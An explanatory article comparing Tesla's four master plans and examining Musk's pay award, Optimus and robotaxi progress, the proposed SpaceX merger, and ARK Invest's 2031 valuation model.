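# Tesla's Master Plan Part IV and the debate over valuing Tesla as an AI company

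## What the four master plans say

Tesla is an American maker of electric cars, batteries and solar equipment. Since 2006 the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have set out its long-term aims in four public master plans. The overall goal of the first three was to replace fossil fuels. In Part IV, published in September 2025, the goal became "sustainable abundance", meaning an end to scarcity through cheap clean energy, self-driving vehicles and robot labour. The change added to an existing debate among investors over whether Tesla is a carmaker or an artificial intelligence (AI) company that also makes cars.

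Tesla's revenue still comes mostly from cars. When Part IV came out, Axios, in *Musk: 80% of Tesla value will be Optimus robots*, put the automotive share at about three quarters, essentially from the Model 3 and Model Y. The rest came from energy products and services. The hopes for AI depend on newer products. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is paid driver-assistance software that requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in October 2026, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, points out that this count includes people who bought the software outright. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver, and Robotaxi is also the name of Tesla's ride service. Tesla built the Cybercab for that service. It has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals,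 and its price is $29,990 according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Optimus is Tesla's humanoid robot, which Musk expects to make at scale from around the fourth quarter of 2027.

Tesla's market capitalisation, its share price multiplied by the number of shares, was $1.68 trillion in early December 2026, according to *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜*, a report by 胡 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Investors who see Tesla as a carmaker will compare that sum with the number of cars it sells and the profit on each, while those who see it as an AI company will compare it with profits from robotaxis and robots, most of which have yet to be earned. Tesla has set out its own view of what kind of company it is in its master plans.

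### Parts I and II: cheaper cars, then cars that drive themselves

*The Secret Tesla Motors Master Plan* (Musk, 2006) argued that a young company could hardly begin with a cheap electric car, because almost any new technology is expensive per unit until it has been refined. Tesla would begin with the Roadster, an $89,000 sports car for people willing to pay a premium, and put all its free cash flow into developing the next model. The second model would be a four-door family car at roughly half the price, and the third would be cheaper still. Tesla would also market solar panels from SolarCity, which Musk also financed. The purpose was to speed the move from a "mine-and-burn hydrocarbon economy" to a solar electric one.

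Much of the post is arithmetic. Critics said that electric cars merely shift emissions from the exhaust pipe to the power station, and Musk answered by tracing the energy in natural gas from the well to the wheel. About 52.5% of it reaches the electric outlet, 86% of that remains after charging and discharging the battery, and the Roadster travels 2.53 km on each remaining megajoule. Multiplying these figures gives 1.14 km per megajoule of gas, about twice his figure for a Toyota Prius (0.56). The post states all of these inputs, so readers can dispute them. It lists a sequence of products, with prices for the first two, but no dates or production volumes.

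Ten years later Musk (2016), in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, declared the first plan nearly complete and set four new aims:

- Tesla would merge with SolarCity and sell a solar roof and battery as a single product.
- It would add a compact SUV, a pickup, a heavy truck and a small bus, with the truck and bus ready for unveiling in 2017.
- It would develop self-driving "10X safer than manual" by learning from the miles that its customers' cars covered.
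- Owners would be able to add their cars to a shared fleet by tapping a button in an app, and the cars would earn money while the owners were at work or on holiday.

The argument for the shared fleet was that owners use most cars for only 5% to 10% of the day, so a car that could work the remaining hours should be worth several times as much as one that could not. This was already the core of the case for robotaxis. The shared fleet also changed the older plan. Musk now thought that Tesla would probably not need a car cheaper than the Model 3, because fares would bring down the cost of owning one. He expected worldwide regulatory approval to take something like 6 billion miles of driving, and the fleet was then covering just over 3 million a day. At that pace the total would take about five and a half years, or less if the fleet grew.

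### Part III: an energy budget for the world

Tesla's *Master Plan Part 3* (2023), a technical paper of about forty pages, is credited to "The Tesla Team", not Musk. It explains how the whole world could run without fossil fuels. Its six steps are to power the existing grid with renewables, switch to electric vehicles, switch to heat pumps, electrify high-temperature industrial heat and hydrogen production, find sustainable fuel for ships and planes, and manufacture the equipment for all of this.

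Tesla's engineers took hourly electricity demand in the United States and added the demand that electric cars, heat pumps and the other changes would create. They then used an optimisation model to find the cheapest mix of generation and storage that would meet the total in every hour of four years of real weather. They multiplied the US results by six to estimate figures for the world, which they describe as a significant simplification.

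The result is 30 terawatts of renewable generating capacity and 240 terawatt-hours of storage (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Nearly half of the storage, 112 terawatt-hours, is in the batteries of road vehicles. Tesla puts the investment at $10 trillion over twenty years, compared with $14 trillion for fossil fuels if spending on them stayed at its 2022 rate. The comparison is loose because the $10 trillion mainly covers the factories, mines and refineries needed to make the equipment, rather than the equipment itself.

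These figures are also for the whole world and set no output for Tesla, so nobody can hold the company to them. AI is almost absent from the paper, apart from a remark that autonomy could reduce the number of vehicles the world needs because each would be in use more of the time. When Musk presented the plan in March 2023, a month before the full paper appeared, the lack of detail, of new vehicles and of anything on self-driving disappointed investors, and the shares fell 8%, according to Physics World. By August 2025 Musk himself was calling Part III "too complex for almost anyone to understand". In *Tesla Unveils ‘Master Plan Part IV’ With Focus on Sustainable Abundance*, Crouse (2025) quotes that remark alongside Musk's description of Part IV as "concise".

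### Part IV: sustainable abundance

Musk sketched Part IV at a staff meeting in March 2025. According to Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, he described combining autonomous cars and humanoid robots with solar power and battery storage. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first time Musk had publicly tied Tesla's sustainable energy mission to this newer vision.

Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV*, dated 1 September 2025, is about a thousand words long and consists mostly of five guiding principles. The first is "Growth is infinite". Tesla argues that growth in one area need not mean decline in another and that better technology can remedy shortages, citing industrial revolutions, the semiconductor and the internet. Those examples show that technology can expand an economy, but not that growth has no limit. Part IV doesn't estimate the minerals needed, although Tesla had addressed the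 same concern that way two years earlier, including an estimate that solar panels would take 13% of known silver reserves.

The second principle, "Innovation removes constraints", draws on Tesla's history with batteries, which few people once thought could be cheap and plentiful enough to replace fossil fuels in road transport. This is the best-supported passage in the document, though success with batteries is weak evidence that Tesla will succeed with robots.

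The products appear under the third principle, "Technology solves tangible problems". Tesla writes that solar power and storage make clean electricity more available and reliable, and that autonomous vehicles could make transport cheaper, safer and less polluting. It also writes that Optimus is changing how people see labour, how much of it is available and what it can do. Tesla uses the present tense here and in its claim that monotonous or dangerous jobs "can now be accomplished by other means", which is odd because Optimus was not on sale. The company says the robot's purpose is to give people more time for what they love. A worker replaced by a robot would have more time but would lose a wage, and the document does not discuss wages.

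The last two principles, "Autonomy must benefit all of humanity" and "Greater access drives greater growth", concern who gains, and the introduction describes economic growth "shared by all". The plan comes closest to explaining how this would happen when it says that Tesla wants advanced products to be affordable and available at scale. A cheap enough robotaxi would serve people who cannot afford a car, but the plan gives no prices, and low fares do not help a taxi driver who has lost the work. The plan also proposes no scheme for sharing ownership or profits, and no body to check whether humanity has benefited. At the December 2026 shareholder meeting, Musk spoke of "universal high income", according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会*, 2026), but that phrase also describes an outcome rather than a way to reach it.

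The plan states its mission after the principles: "We're accelerating the world's transition to sustainable abundance." The old mission was the same except that the last word was "energy". Electrek (2025) objects that energy is a tangible climate metric, while abundance is an economic concept that depends on automation and AI. The objection is a good one because abundance, unlike clean power, has no agreed unit of measurement. Tesla warns that the task will be extremely difficult and predicts that critics will see they were wrong once the company has succeeded. The plan gives no date or test for that prediction, so no setback could count against it. It also gives no production volumes or budget.

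On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk announced that he would replace "sustainable" in Tesla's mission with "amazing", which he found "more joyful", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Says He’s Removing ‘Sustainable’ From Tesla’s Mission*. Tesla made the change official on 21 January 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Tesla Officially Announces New Mission* (2026). Part IV still has the older phrase.

### What changed between the plans

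| Plan | Goal | Means | Measurable commitments | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part I (2006) | A solar electric economy | A sports car, then cheaper cars, each helping to pay for the next; solar panels | Second model at about half of $89,000; no dates or volumes | None |
| Part II (2016) | Faster arrival of sustainable energy | Solar roofs with batteries, more vehicle types, self-driving, a shared fleet | Self-driving ten times safer than manual driving; truck and bus ready to unveil in 2017 | Self-driving is one of four aims, and the shared fleet depends on it |
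| Part III (2023) | A world energy system without fossil fuels | Renewables, storage, electric transport and heat | 240 TWh of storage, 30 TW of generation, $10 trillion; all for the world, none for Tesla | One remark on autonomy and fleet size |
| Part IV (2025) | Sustainable abundance | Autonomous vehicles, Optimus, solar power and storage | None | Central |

Optimus is the only product in Part IV with no forerunner in the earlier plans. Self-driving cars, a ride service, solar power and batteries all go back to 2016 or before, but Tesla changed their order of priority. In Part II, self-driving was a way to get more use out of electric cars and so speed the shift to sustainable energy, whereas in Part IV the cars and batteries are the foundation for autonomy and robots. Musk later told shareholders, in December 2026, that in the long run Optimus might bring in about 80% of revenue, the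 Cybercab 15% and everything else 5%, according to *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026) from the financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网).

Part IV makes Tesla's break with its earlier plans look sharper than it was. In the PDF, Tesla labels Part II "Integrating Clean Energy Generation and Storage", which describes only one of the four aims it set out in 2016. The label omits self-driving and the shared fleet, so a reader who knew the plans only from this page would think autonomy was a new aim.

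### How far Tesla carried out Parts I and II

Tesla did what Musk said it would do in Part I. Fortune (2016) identified the Roadster as the sports car, the Model S as the cheaper car and the Model 3, which had not yet been released, as the mass-market car, with SolarCity supplying the solar power. The plan set no dates, so the Model 3 was not late by its terms.

Musk has given conflicting accounts of whether Part II is complete. In March 2025 he told staff that Parts I and II were complete, but Electrek objected that the self-driving was unfinished. By late August he expected to complete Part II in 2026.

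Tesla came closest to meeting its vehicle aims. It sells a compact SUV (the Model Y) and a pickup (the Cybertruck). It unveiled its heavy truck, the Semi, in November 2017, as Musk had said it would, but did not deliver the first ones to customers until December 2022. It had no bus on sale when it published Part IV. Crouse credits Tesla with expanding battery storage. But according to O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla’s fourth ‘Master Plan’ reads like LLM-generated nonsense*, the company has redesigned its solar roof several times and has not sold it at any real scale.

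Self-driving is harder to assess. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina, gives Tesla's figures from the December 2026 meeting, which put the rate of major accidents in cars using its driver assistance at one ninth of the average on American roads. That is close to the tenfold target, but the American average includes older cars with fewer safety features, and drivers of every kind. The Tesla cars also had a human supervising the software, so the figure doesn't show whether Tesla has reached its target for cars that drive themselves.

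Crouse wrote in September 2025 that the income for owners had not materialised, and fifteen months later Musk was still speaking of all Tesla's models joining the robotaxi fleet as something for the future. By then Tesla's own ride service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 新浪汽车. In 2016 Musk had expected customers' cars to make up the fleet, with Tesla running its own cars only in cities where too few customers' cars were available. The difference matters for Tesla's valuation because Tesla has to pay for the cars in its own fleet.

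### The complaint of vagueness

Most reviewers of Part IV complained that it was vague. Electrek's *Tesla releases ‘Master Plan Part 4’, a smorgasbord of vague AI promises* was the harshest. In it, Fred Lambert, the site's editor-in-chief, contrasted the plan with the clear steps and product roadmap of the first two and called it "opium" for shareholders who want to own an AI stock. Lambert accepted that a cheap, capable humanoid robot would be valuable, but he wanted Tesla to show one first, since by his account humans had remotely controlled Optimus in all its demonstrations. In a calmer piece for the technology site eWeek, Crouse found fewer specific goals than in Part III and a tone reminiscent of AI-generated writing. O'Kane suspected that Tesla had gone vague because it had not finished the earlier plans, which may be right but is a guess about the company's intentions.

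Torossian (2025) argued in *What Exactly Is Going On With Tesla's Master Plan Part 4?* that without timelines or milestones, employees, investors and partners have no clear direction, and rivals with more concrete roadmaps benefit from the comparison.

A short plan without dates can still work, as Part I did. Part III had more numbers than any of the others, but investors could learn very little about Tesla from them. However, an outsider could follow Part I by checking whether the next car appeared and was cheaper than the last, while Part IV offers no such sequence.

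A master plan is a good guide to what management wants to do first and how it would like investors to see the company. Musk wrote in Part II that his main reason for writing Part I was to explain how Tesla's actions fitted into a larger picture. But even a precise plan cannot establish whether a robot will work, what it will cost to make or how many people will buy one, and Part IV contains no number that an analyst could use as a starting point for valuing Optimus.

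The plans also don't bind anyone. Part II ends with a notice that its forward-looking statements may prove wrong and that Tesla has no obligation to update them. The company took Part I off its website in August 2024 (Rogelberg, 2024, *Tesla scrubs Elon Musk's original brainchild manifesto from its website*), though the text is there again now. The writer Dave Karpf, whose argument Indie Auto (2025) summarises, thinks the most important thing about the plans is that Musk isn't held accountable for them and does not have to give the money back when the predictions fail.

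Musk agreed with the main criticism of Part IV, that it was short on specifics, and said that more would follow, according to Axios. He has since given some in remarks to investors, including a date for Optimus. The firmest number is a target, set in October 2026, of five million cars a year by 2030. WinFuture's *Absatz sinkt, Musk will mehr* (2026) contrasts that target with the falling sales of the preceding years, and *Musk and Tesla Target a Big 2030 Milestone* (De Lombaerde, 2026) notes that it would require about twice Tesla's present production capacity.

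## What Tesla has done since the plan

Part IV has no targets, but in the month it was published Tesla's board asked shareholders to approve a pay award for Musk with many targets. Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, said in a campaign video that the award was "bringing to life the Master Plan IV", according to a transcript Tesla filed with the US securities regulator. Tesla's campaign site for the vote also had a page about the plan. The award is therefore the best available evidence of what the directors thought the plan would involve in practice.

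### Musk's pay award

Musk can earn 423.7 million shares, about 12% of the company, in twelve instalments. For each instalment, R&D World reports, Tesla's market capitalisation must reach a set level, averaged over both 30 days and six months, and Tesla must have met enough of twelve operational milestones. The first level is $2 trillion. Denholm explained in another Tesla filing that the level then rises by $0.5 trillion for each instalment until the last two, when it rises by $1 trillion each, ending at $8.5 trillion.

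Four of the operational milestones concern products. The other eight are levels of adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, and the highest is $400 billion a year. According to Meridian (2025), the first instalment of shares requires any one of the twelve milestones, the second requires any two, and so on. Musk fully owns the shares only after seven and a half to ten years, and only if he keeps working for Tesla.

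Most of the latest figures in the table come from 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (2026), a Tencent News report on Tesla's third-quarter results. The robotaxi count, from MarketBeat (2026), is almost a year old. The profit figure is the sum of four quarters, calculated from Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update*, its second-quarter update and 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026).

| Milestone | Required | Latest figure | Source |
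|---|---|---|---|
| Market capitalisation | $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion | $1.68 trillion (December 2026) | 胡 |
| Vehicles delivered, all years | 20 million | Just over 10 million | 苏 |
| Active FSD subscriptions | 10 million | 1.74 million | 苏 |
| Robots delivered | 1 million | None to outside customers | 苏 |
| Robotaxis in commercial operation | 1 million | About 500 cars giving paid rides (January 2026) | MarketBeat |
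| Adjusted EBITDA | Up to $400 billion a year | About $15 billion (year to September 2026) | Tesla, 财联社 |

Some milestones are much harder than others. At the third quarter's pace, Tesla would deliver the remaining ten million vehicles in about five years. FSD subscriptions grew 67% in the past year, and at that rate they would pass ten million in about three and a half years. If Tesla met only these two milestones and its market capitalisation reached $2.5 trillion, Musk would earn about 2% of the company, worth about $50 billion, even if Tesla had no robots or driverless taxis. The full award requires a million robots, a million driverless taxis and a profit more than 25 times the current one.

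Supporters focused on how hard the full award would be to earn. Tesla's *supportive commentary*, a collection of press articles and statements, includes a Financial Times piece that calls the full award "fiendishly difficult" to get and notes that Musk must also produce a succession plan. Opponents were more concerned with how the company was being run. SHARE (2025), a Canadian investor group, published a letter urging shareholders to vote no. It argued that Tesla's declining performance called for better oversight and noted that the share price had moved by at least 5% on 33 days that year. Laura Montoya, the state treasurer of New Mexico, whose pension funds own Tesla shares, called the award "unconscionable" in a press article that Tesla filed. Denholm replied that the award was about future performance and that Musk would get nothing if he missed the goals. Her reply answers the charge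 that Tesla was rewarding him for a bad year, but it doesn't address the complaint about oversight.

Musk's own argument for the award was about control. On an earnings call in October 2025, according to Longport, he said he was uneasy about building a "robot army" without "strong influence" over the company. Whoever directs a company with millions of capable robots will have considerable power, and a founder might reasonably not want to leave that power to whoever buys the shares. But the award is a poor remedy, because Musk can't earn all of it until Tesla has delivered a million robots, and by then much of the army would exist. Musk also assumes that the robots are safer under him than under someone whom shareholders could dismiss, and each extra vote he holds makes it harder for shareholders to act if he is wrong.

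Shareholders approved the award in November 2025. It is the largest ever, according to *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom* (Sriram and Roy, 2026). In December 2026, shareholders also backed Tesla's executive pay in a non-binding advisory vote.

### More research, less profit

Tesla's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $28.05 billion, almost the same as a year earlier. Cars brought in $20.56 billion (73%), energy $2.88 billion, and services and other business $4.61 billion. Tesla does not report revenue from robotaxis or robots separately, and it counts FSD revenue with the cars.

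Net profit fell 43% to $787 million, partly because Tesla earned about $300 million less from regulatory credits, which other carmakers buy to meet emissions rules. Excluding those credits, the gross margin on cars rose from 15.4% to 18.1%, which Tesla attributed partly to FSD subscriptions. The larger change was in research and development spending, which rose by about $1.1 billion, or 69%, to $2.76 billion. That increase was larger than the fall in operating profit, from $1.62 billion to $718 million. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) also links the fall to spending on AI and Optimus.

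The large drop in profit that Tesla has accepted to pay for its plan is better evidence of a change of direction than anything in Part IV, since a company can publish a plan for almost nothing. However, a robot that fails can cost as much to develop as one that works. Tesla must record research costs when it incurs them, and any Optimus sales are more than a year away, so its accounts would look much the same today whether or not the research was going to succeed.

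The cars have changed less. Of the 486,532 vehicles Tesla delivered in the quarter, 98% were the Model 3 or Model Y (Tesla, 2026). Tesla has begun making the Semi on a high-volume line in Nevada. In October it showed a new Roadster that it plans to produce from 2028, but the research firm Morningstar expects sales of fewer than 2,000 Roadsters a year. The Cybercab is the only new car Tesla intends to make in very large numbers, and Musk said Tesla would own and operate the great majority of them. He therefore still prefers offering cheap rides to selling a cheaper car, as he did in 2016.

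Energy, the centre of the earlier plans, had a mixed quarter. Tesla installed 10% more storage than a year earlier but earned 16% less from it, partly because it gave customers tariff-related refunds. Musk said Tesla had already sold almost all the large batteries it could make in 2027, and the company expects data centres to increase demand. Tesla can therefore profit from other companies' spending on AI even if its own AI products disappoint.

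### The spending cut

Tesla spent $4.73 billion on factories, computers and other equipment in the third quarter, twice as much as a year earlier but well short of the $7.5 billion that analysts expected, according to Reuters' *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026). Tesla also cut its 2026 spending forecast from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, without saying what it would spend less on.

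Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, attributed the savings to efficient use of capital. Haris Khurshid, chief investment officer at Karobaar Capital, told Cailian Press that lower spending was good only if it did not hurt growth. He wanted to know whether Tesla had just moved spending from one quarter to another or whether the robotaxi and Optimus projects were running late.

Tesla spent less than analysts expected partly because it had not yet paid for some equipment and construction. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* that the amount booked but unpaid rose from $2.63 billion in June to $3.67 billion in September. That increase would account for over a third of the gap. Lambert also calculates that Tesla would have had to spend about $12 billion in the last three months of the year to reach the old forecast of $25 billion, more than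 double its biggest quarter so far, so the forecast was out of reach by October whatever the reason for the gap.

Efficiency seems unlikely to be the full explanation. As recently as July, Tesla was building as fast as it could without waste and was willing to lose a little efficiency to save time, according to the summary in Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. The robotaxi service is also behind schedule. In January, management expected fully autonomous rides in dozens of American cities by the end of the year, as MarketBeat reported, but in early December they were available in eight. However, Musk said that most of the equipment for the first Optimus line had arrived, so a shortage of machinery isn't holding it back. Some projects have probably been delayed, but Tesla hasn't published the breakdown by project needed to determine how many.

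The cut only returns Tesla's spending forecast to the roughly $20 billion it gave at the start of 2026, which is still more than twice the $8.5 billion it spent in 2025. Taneja expects spending to rise again over the next few years.

Much of the money is going into computing. Data-centre operators often measure computing capacity by the electricity it uses, and Tesla wants 400 megawatts for training AI by the end of 2026. In October, its two main clusters in Texas had a little over 225 megawatts combined. Tesla is also designing its own chips. The next one, AI5, should enter mass production in the second quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网. Tesla says AI5 will have about ten times the computing power of the AI4 chip now in its cars.

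A more ambitious project is Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla is developing with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. Tesla plans to start installing equipment at a research plant in Austin in the first half of 2027. In October Musk aimed to mass-produce useful chips around the third quarter of 2028, but by the December shareholder meeting the target had moved to the end of that year. Tesla has never run a chip factory, so this spending carries a risk largely separate from those of its cars and robots.

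### Optimus: production before customers

Tesla started making Optimus on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, it had planned to start by the end of 2026, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, so it met its target. For now, the robots work inside Tesla and collect training data. Tesla describes them as the first production-quality Optimus robots and considers its manufacturing process suitable for commercial products.

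Musk was more cautious on the October earnings call. He expected to need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. The design was still changing, and a lot of work remained on the AI, mechanics, safety, reliability and durability. He hoped to solve these problems by about the end of 2027 and then begin deliveries to outside customers. The first robots would do dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work in industry, and robots for homes would come later. Tesla has nevertheless begun building a second robot factory in Austin, with a target capacity of ten million robots a year.

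Training the robots is particularly difficult because no fleet of them supplies data as Tesla's customers do every day by driving. Musk therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in simulation and in the real world, after basic training on human demonstrations. This seems a sensible way to get the data, but it also means that rising production will be weak evidence of demand, since Tesla can make as many robots for its own use as it is willing to pay for. An order from another company at a price that covers the cost would be much stronger evidence. Taneja said it was too early to judge whether Tesla would meet its cost target. So far the cost is heading towards the level that Tesla expects for the Cybercab.

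### Robotaxis and FSD

The robotaxi service is further along. Tesla began carrying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, and Musk said the fleet there grew tenfold in about a month. By the end of September, Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly two million miles with no human driver, and by December they had covered ten million, according to Sina Auto (新浪汽车). Cybercabs have since reached the Dallas area, and Tesla planned to add Miami in December, then Las Vegas and Arizona.

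Tesla reports that the service's cars caused no injuries and hit no pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October 2026. That is encouraging, but the cars had probably driven no more than about three million miles by then. A service with a true rate of one injury per million miles would still have about a 5% chance of driving three million miles without one. The much larger mileage since October will be a better test.

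The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets federal safety standards. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles. Tesla asked for more time, but the agency allowed only 30 days, so the answers were due on 30 October. Tesla already has the capacity to build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, so an unfavourable finding could affect the whole programme.

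Musk told shareholders that Tesla would also sell Cybercabs, "a few" in December and more in 2027. One obstacle, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports, is that Tesla has not finished the software that would let owners move a stuck Cybercab remotely, as its staff now do.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said that other customers' cars may join the fleet from about the second quarter of 2027. He said that the Model Y and the Cybercab run the same software, which Tesla began sending to North American customers in November as FSD version 15. It is less clear which cars will qualify. In *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, Lambert (2026) criticises the company for passing over a popular question about upgrades for cars with an older onboard computer.

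For now, Tesla's main AI product is FSD (Supervised), and people are paying for it. More than three quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America come with a subscription, nearly 20 percentage points more than in the second quarter. In Europe, where Tesla needs regulators' approval, FSD had over 100,000 users in nine EU countries by October, and Finland and Italy have since joined them. These figures show demand for software that drives most of the time, but not what people would pay for a car that needs no supervision, or whether Tesla can supply one to the public.

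### The proposed merger with SpaceX

Tesla may soon merge with SpaceX. On 20 October 2026 Musk confirmed that each company had set up a special committee of independent directors to discuss a merger. He called the merger "a good idea" but warned against treating it as certain, and said he was staying out of the committees' discussions because of his conflict of interest. Tesla's shareholders would be paid entirely in SpaceX shares. *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the companies could agree on a deal by the end of the year.

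At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Denholm, who leads Tesla's committee, said that the two sides had made progress but had no agreement and could not guarantee one. Shareholders re-elected her at the meeting, although two firms that advise them on how to vote, ISS and Glass Lewis, had recommended against it, partly because the board had not acted on an earlier shareholder vote in favour of annual elections for directors.

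Musk argues for the merger on the grounds that the companies' work overlaps. Both need chips from Terafab, and he also mentions robotics, data centres in orbit and satellite communications. The Terafab argument is the easiest to accept, since two companies that share an expensive factory have to agree on who pays for it and who gets the chips. But they are already building it together as separate companies, so they don't need to merge to cooperate. Investors seem to like the merger, and Sriram and Roy report that Tesla's shares had risen nearly 14% since Musk confirmed the talks.

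The main worry is the exchange ratio, the number of SpaceX shares that Tesla's shareholders would receive for each Tesla share. At early December prices SpaceX was worth $1.88 trillion, somewhat more than Tesla, so an exchange at market value would leave Tesla's shareholders with about 47% of the combined company. Musk owns nearly a fifth of Tesla and has voting control of SpaceX. Lucinda Guthrie of the deal-intelligence firm Mergermarket said investors would check that the ratio did not favour him. His absence from the committees is only partly reassuring, because SpaceX has said that any deal would need his approval. Reuters also points out that SpaceX needs far more capital than Tesla, which could leave less money for robots and robotaxis.

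The merger would need votes in favour from more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, or at least 1.98 billion votes, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). This is harder than winning a majority of the votes cast, because not voting has the same effect as voting no. If three quarters of the shares were voted, two thirds of those would have to be in favour. Musk's stake would provide nearly two fifths of the required votes if the rules let him vote it.

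## How high valuations of Tesla are calculated

Tesla has probably earned little from robotaxis or robots so far, so an analyst who thinks these products make up most of the company's value has to estimate their profits years ahead and work back to a share price.

### The methods

Most such estimates use enterprise value, which is market capitalisation plus debt minus cash. It is the price of the business itself, because a buyer of the whole company would take on its debts and its cash. Analysts often estimate it by multiplying a year's EBITDA, a profit measure like the one in Musk's pay award, by a number called a multiple, which is higher when investors expect fast growth. Gary Black of the investment firm Future Fund puts Tesla's enterprise value at about 73 times its expected EBITDA for 2027, and SpaceX's at about 29 times, according to 金融界's *特斯拉(TSLA.US)股价能到4400美元？* (2026), a report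 on a Chinese financial news site.

A single valuation multiple works poorly for Tesla because selling cars and renting out robots would grow at very different rates. In a sum-of-the-parts valuation, the analyst values each business separately and adds the results. For the cars, last year's profit is a reasonable starting point. For robotaxis, the analyst has to estimate the size of the future market, Tesla's share of it, the profit margin and the multiple, then reduce the result to allow for the delay and the chance of failure. These estimates are judgements, but a reader can see which business each part of the valuation depends on and reject one part while keeping the rest.

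A Monte Carlo model allows for uncertainty about the inputs. For the launch date of robotaxis, for example, the analyst sets a range of dates, with a probability for each, rather than a single date. A computer draws a value at random for every input, works out a share price and repeats the process many times. *ARK's Expected Value For Tesla In 2029* (Keeney, Korus and Maguire, 2024) uses a model with 45 inputs, run a million times. Its base case is the average of all the runs, and its bear and bull cases are the results at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

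### ARK's forecast for 2031

Keeney and her co-authors work for ARK Invest, an American fund manager led by Cathie Wood. ARK published its latest Tesla model, which has 32 inputs, on 19 October 2026. In the base case a Tesla share is worth about $4,400 in 2031.

The calculation starts with the fleet. ARK expects Tesla to have deployed about 8.1 million robotaxis by 2031 and earn $753 billion a year in net ride revenue, according to EconoTimes' *ARK Invest Assigns 80% of Tesla's 2031 Enterprise Value to Robotaxis* (2026). That is about $93,000 a year per car. Because the 8.1 million is a cumulative total, fewer cars would be on the road at once, and each would have to bring in somewhat more.

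In its 2024 model, ARK assumed that other companies would eventually own most of the cars and receive about $0.20 a mile, leaving Tesla with about 80% of the fare, which implies a fare of about $1 a mile. On those terms, a car would have to drive about 116,000 paid miles to earn Tesla $93,000 a year, or nearly 13 hours a day at 25 miles an hour. The new model may require fewer miles, because ARK now argues that better-off travellers will pay more at peak times.

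ARK adds about $212 billion in revenue from Optimus. It projects total revenue of $1.45 trillion, up from $95 billion in 2025, with about $485 billion of the total coming from cars, energy and everything else. It projects that EBITDA will rise from $15 billion to $902 billion, or from 16% of revenue to 62%.

Another report on the same site, 金融界's *方舟预测特斯拉(TSLA.US) 2031 年涨 1100%，五年内或合并 SpaceX(SPCX.US)* (2026), gives the enterprise value as $16.4 trillion, of which robotaxis contribute $13.31 trillion, or about 80%. That enterprise value implies a multiple of about 18, far below today's, so all of the increase ARK predicts comes from higher profit.

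ARK's projected market capitalisation of $17.5 trillion exceeds the enterprise value by about $1.1 trillion, so ARK must expect Tesla to hold that much more in cash than it owes. Dividing $17.5 trillion by the projected share price of $4,400 gives just under 4 billion shares, about as many as exist now, so Tesla would have to fund its expansion while issuing almost no new shares.

Tesla closed at $368.06 on the day ARK published the model. Reaching $4,400 by the end of 2031, 5.2 years later, would take an annual return of about 61% ((4,400 ÷ 368.06)^(1/5.2) − 1). The bear case of $3,300 would still return about 52% a year. The last instalment of Musk's pay award requires a market capitalisation of $8.5 trillion, less than half of ARK's forecast.

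ARK has a financial interest in the result. It held 2,759,800 Tesla shares at the end of June (Ehsan, 2026, *Cathie Wood's ARK Now Sees Tesla at $4,400 a Share by 2031*), worth about $1 billion at October's price. ARK was open about this in 2024, when it warned that its modelling reflected "our biases and long-term positive view of the company". It also put that model online for anyone to test, which few banks do with theirs.

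A comparison with the 2024 model shows where the higher price comes from. The 2024 columns show ARK's examples of outcomes that match its bear and bull prices. The margin and multiple in the last column are calculated from the reported figures.

| | 2024 model, bear example for 2029 | 2024 model, bull example for 2029 | 2026 model, base case for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net ride revenue | $603 billion | $951 billion | $753 billion |
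| EBITDA as a share of revenue | 32% | 32% | 62% |
| Enterprise value divided by EBITDA | 16.8 | 18.1 | 18.2 |
| Market capitalisation | $7.0 trillion | $10.9 trillion | $17.5 trillion |
| Share price | $2,000 | $3,100 | $4,400 |

Tesla is worth 60% more in the new base case than in the old bull example, even though ride revenue is lower and the multiple is almost the same. The main difference is the profit margin, which has nearly doubled. Some of that increase may come from ARK's new assumptions about what customers will pay, and some perhaps from a change in what ARK counts as revenue. With the old margin of 32%, the same revenue and multiple would give an enterprise value of about $8.4 trillion, roughly half of ARK's figure.

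### The price of an Optimus

One pair of numbers in the reports looks wrong. ARK expects Tesla to have sold one million Optimus robots to outside buyers by 2031, and expects Optimus revenue of $212 billion that year. Even if Tesla sold all of them in 2031, it would have to charge an average of $212,000 each, seven times the price of a Cybercab. Tesla expects the two machines to cost about the same to make.

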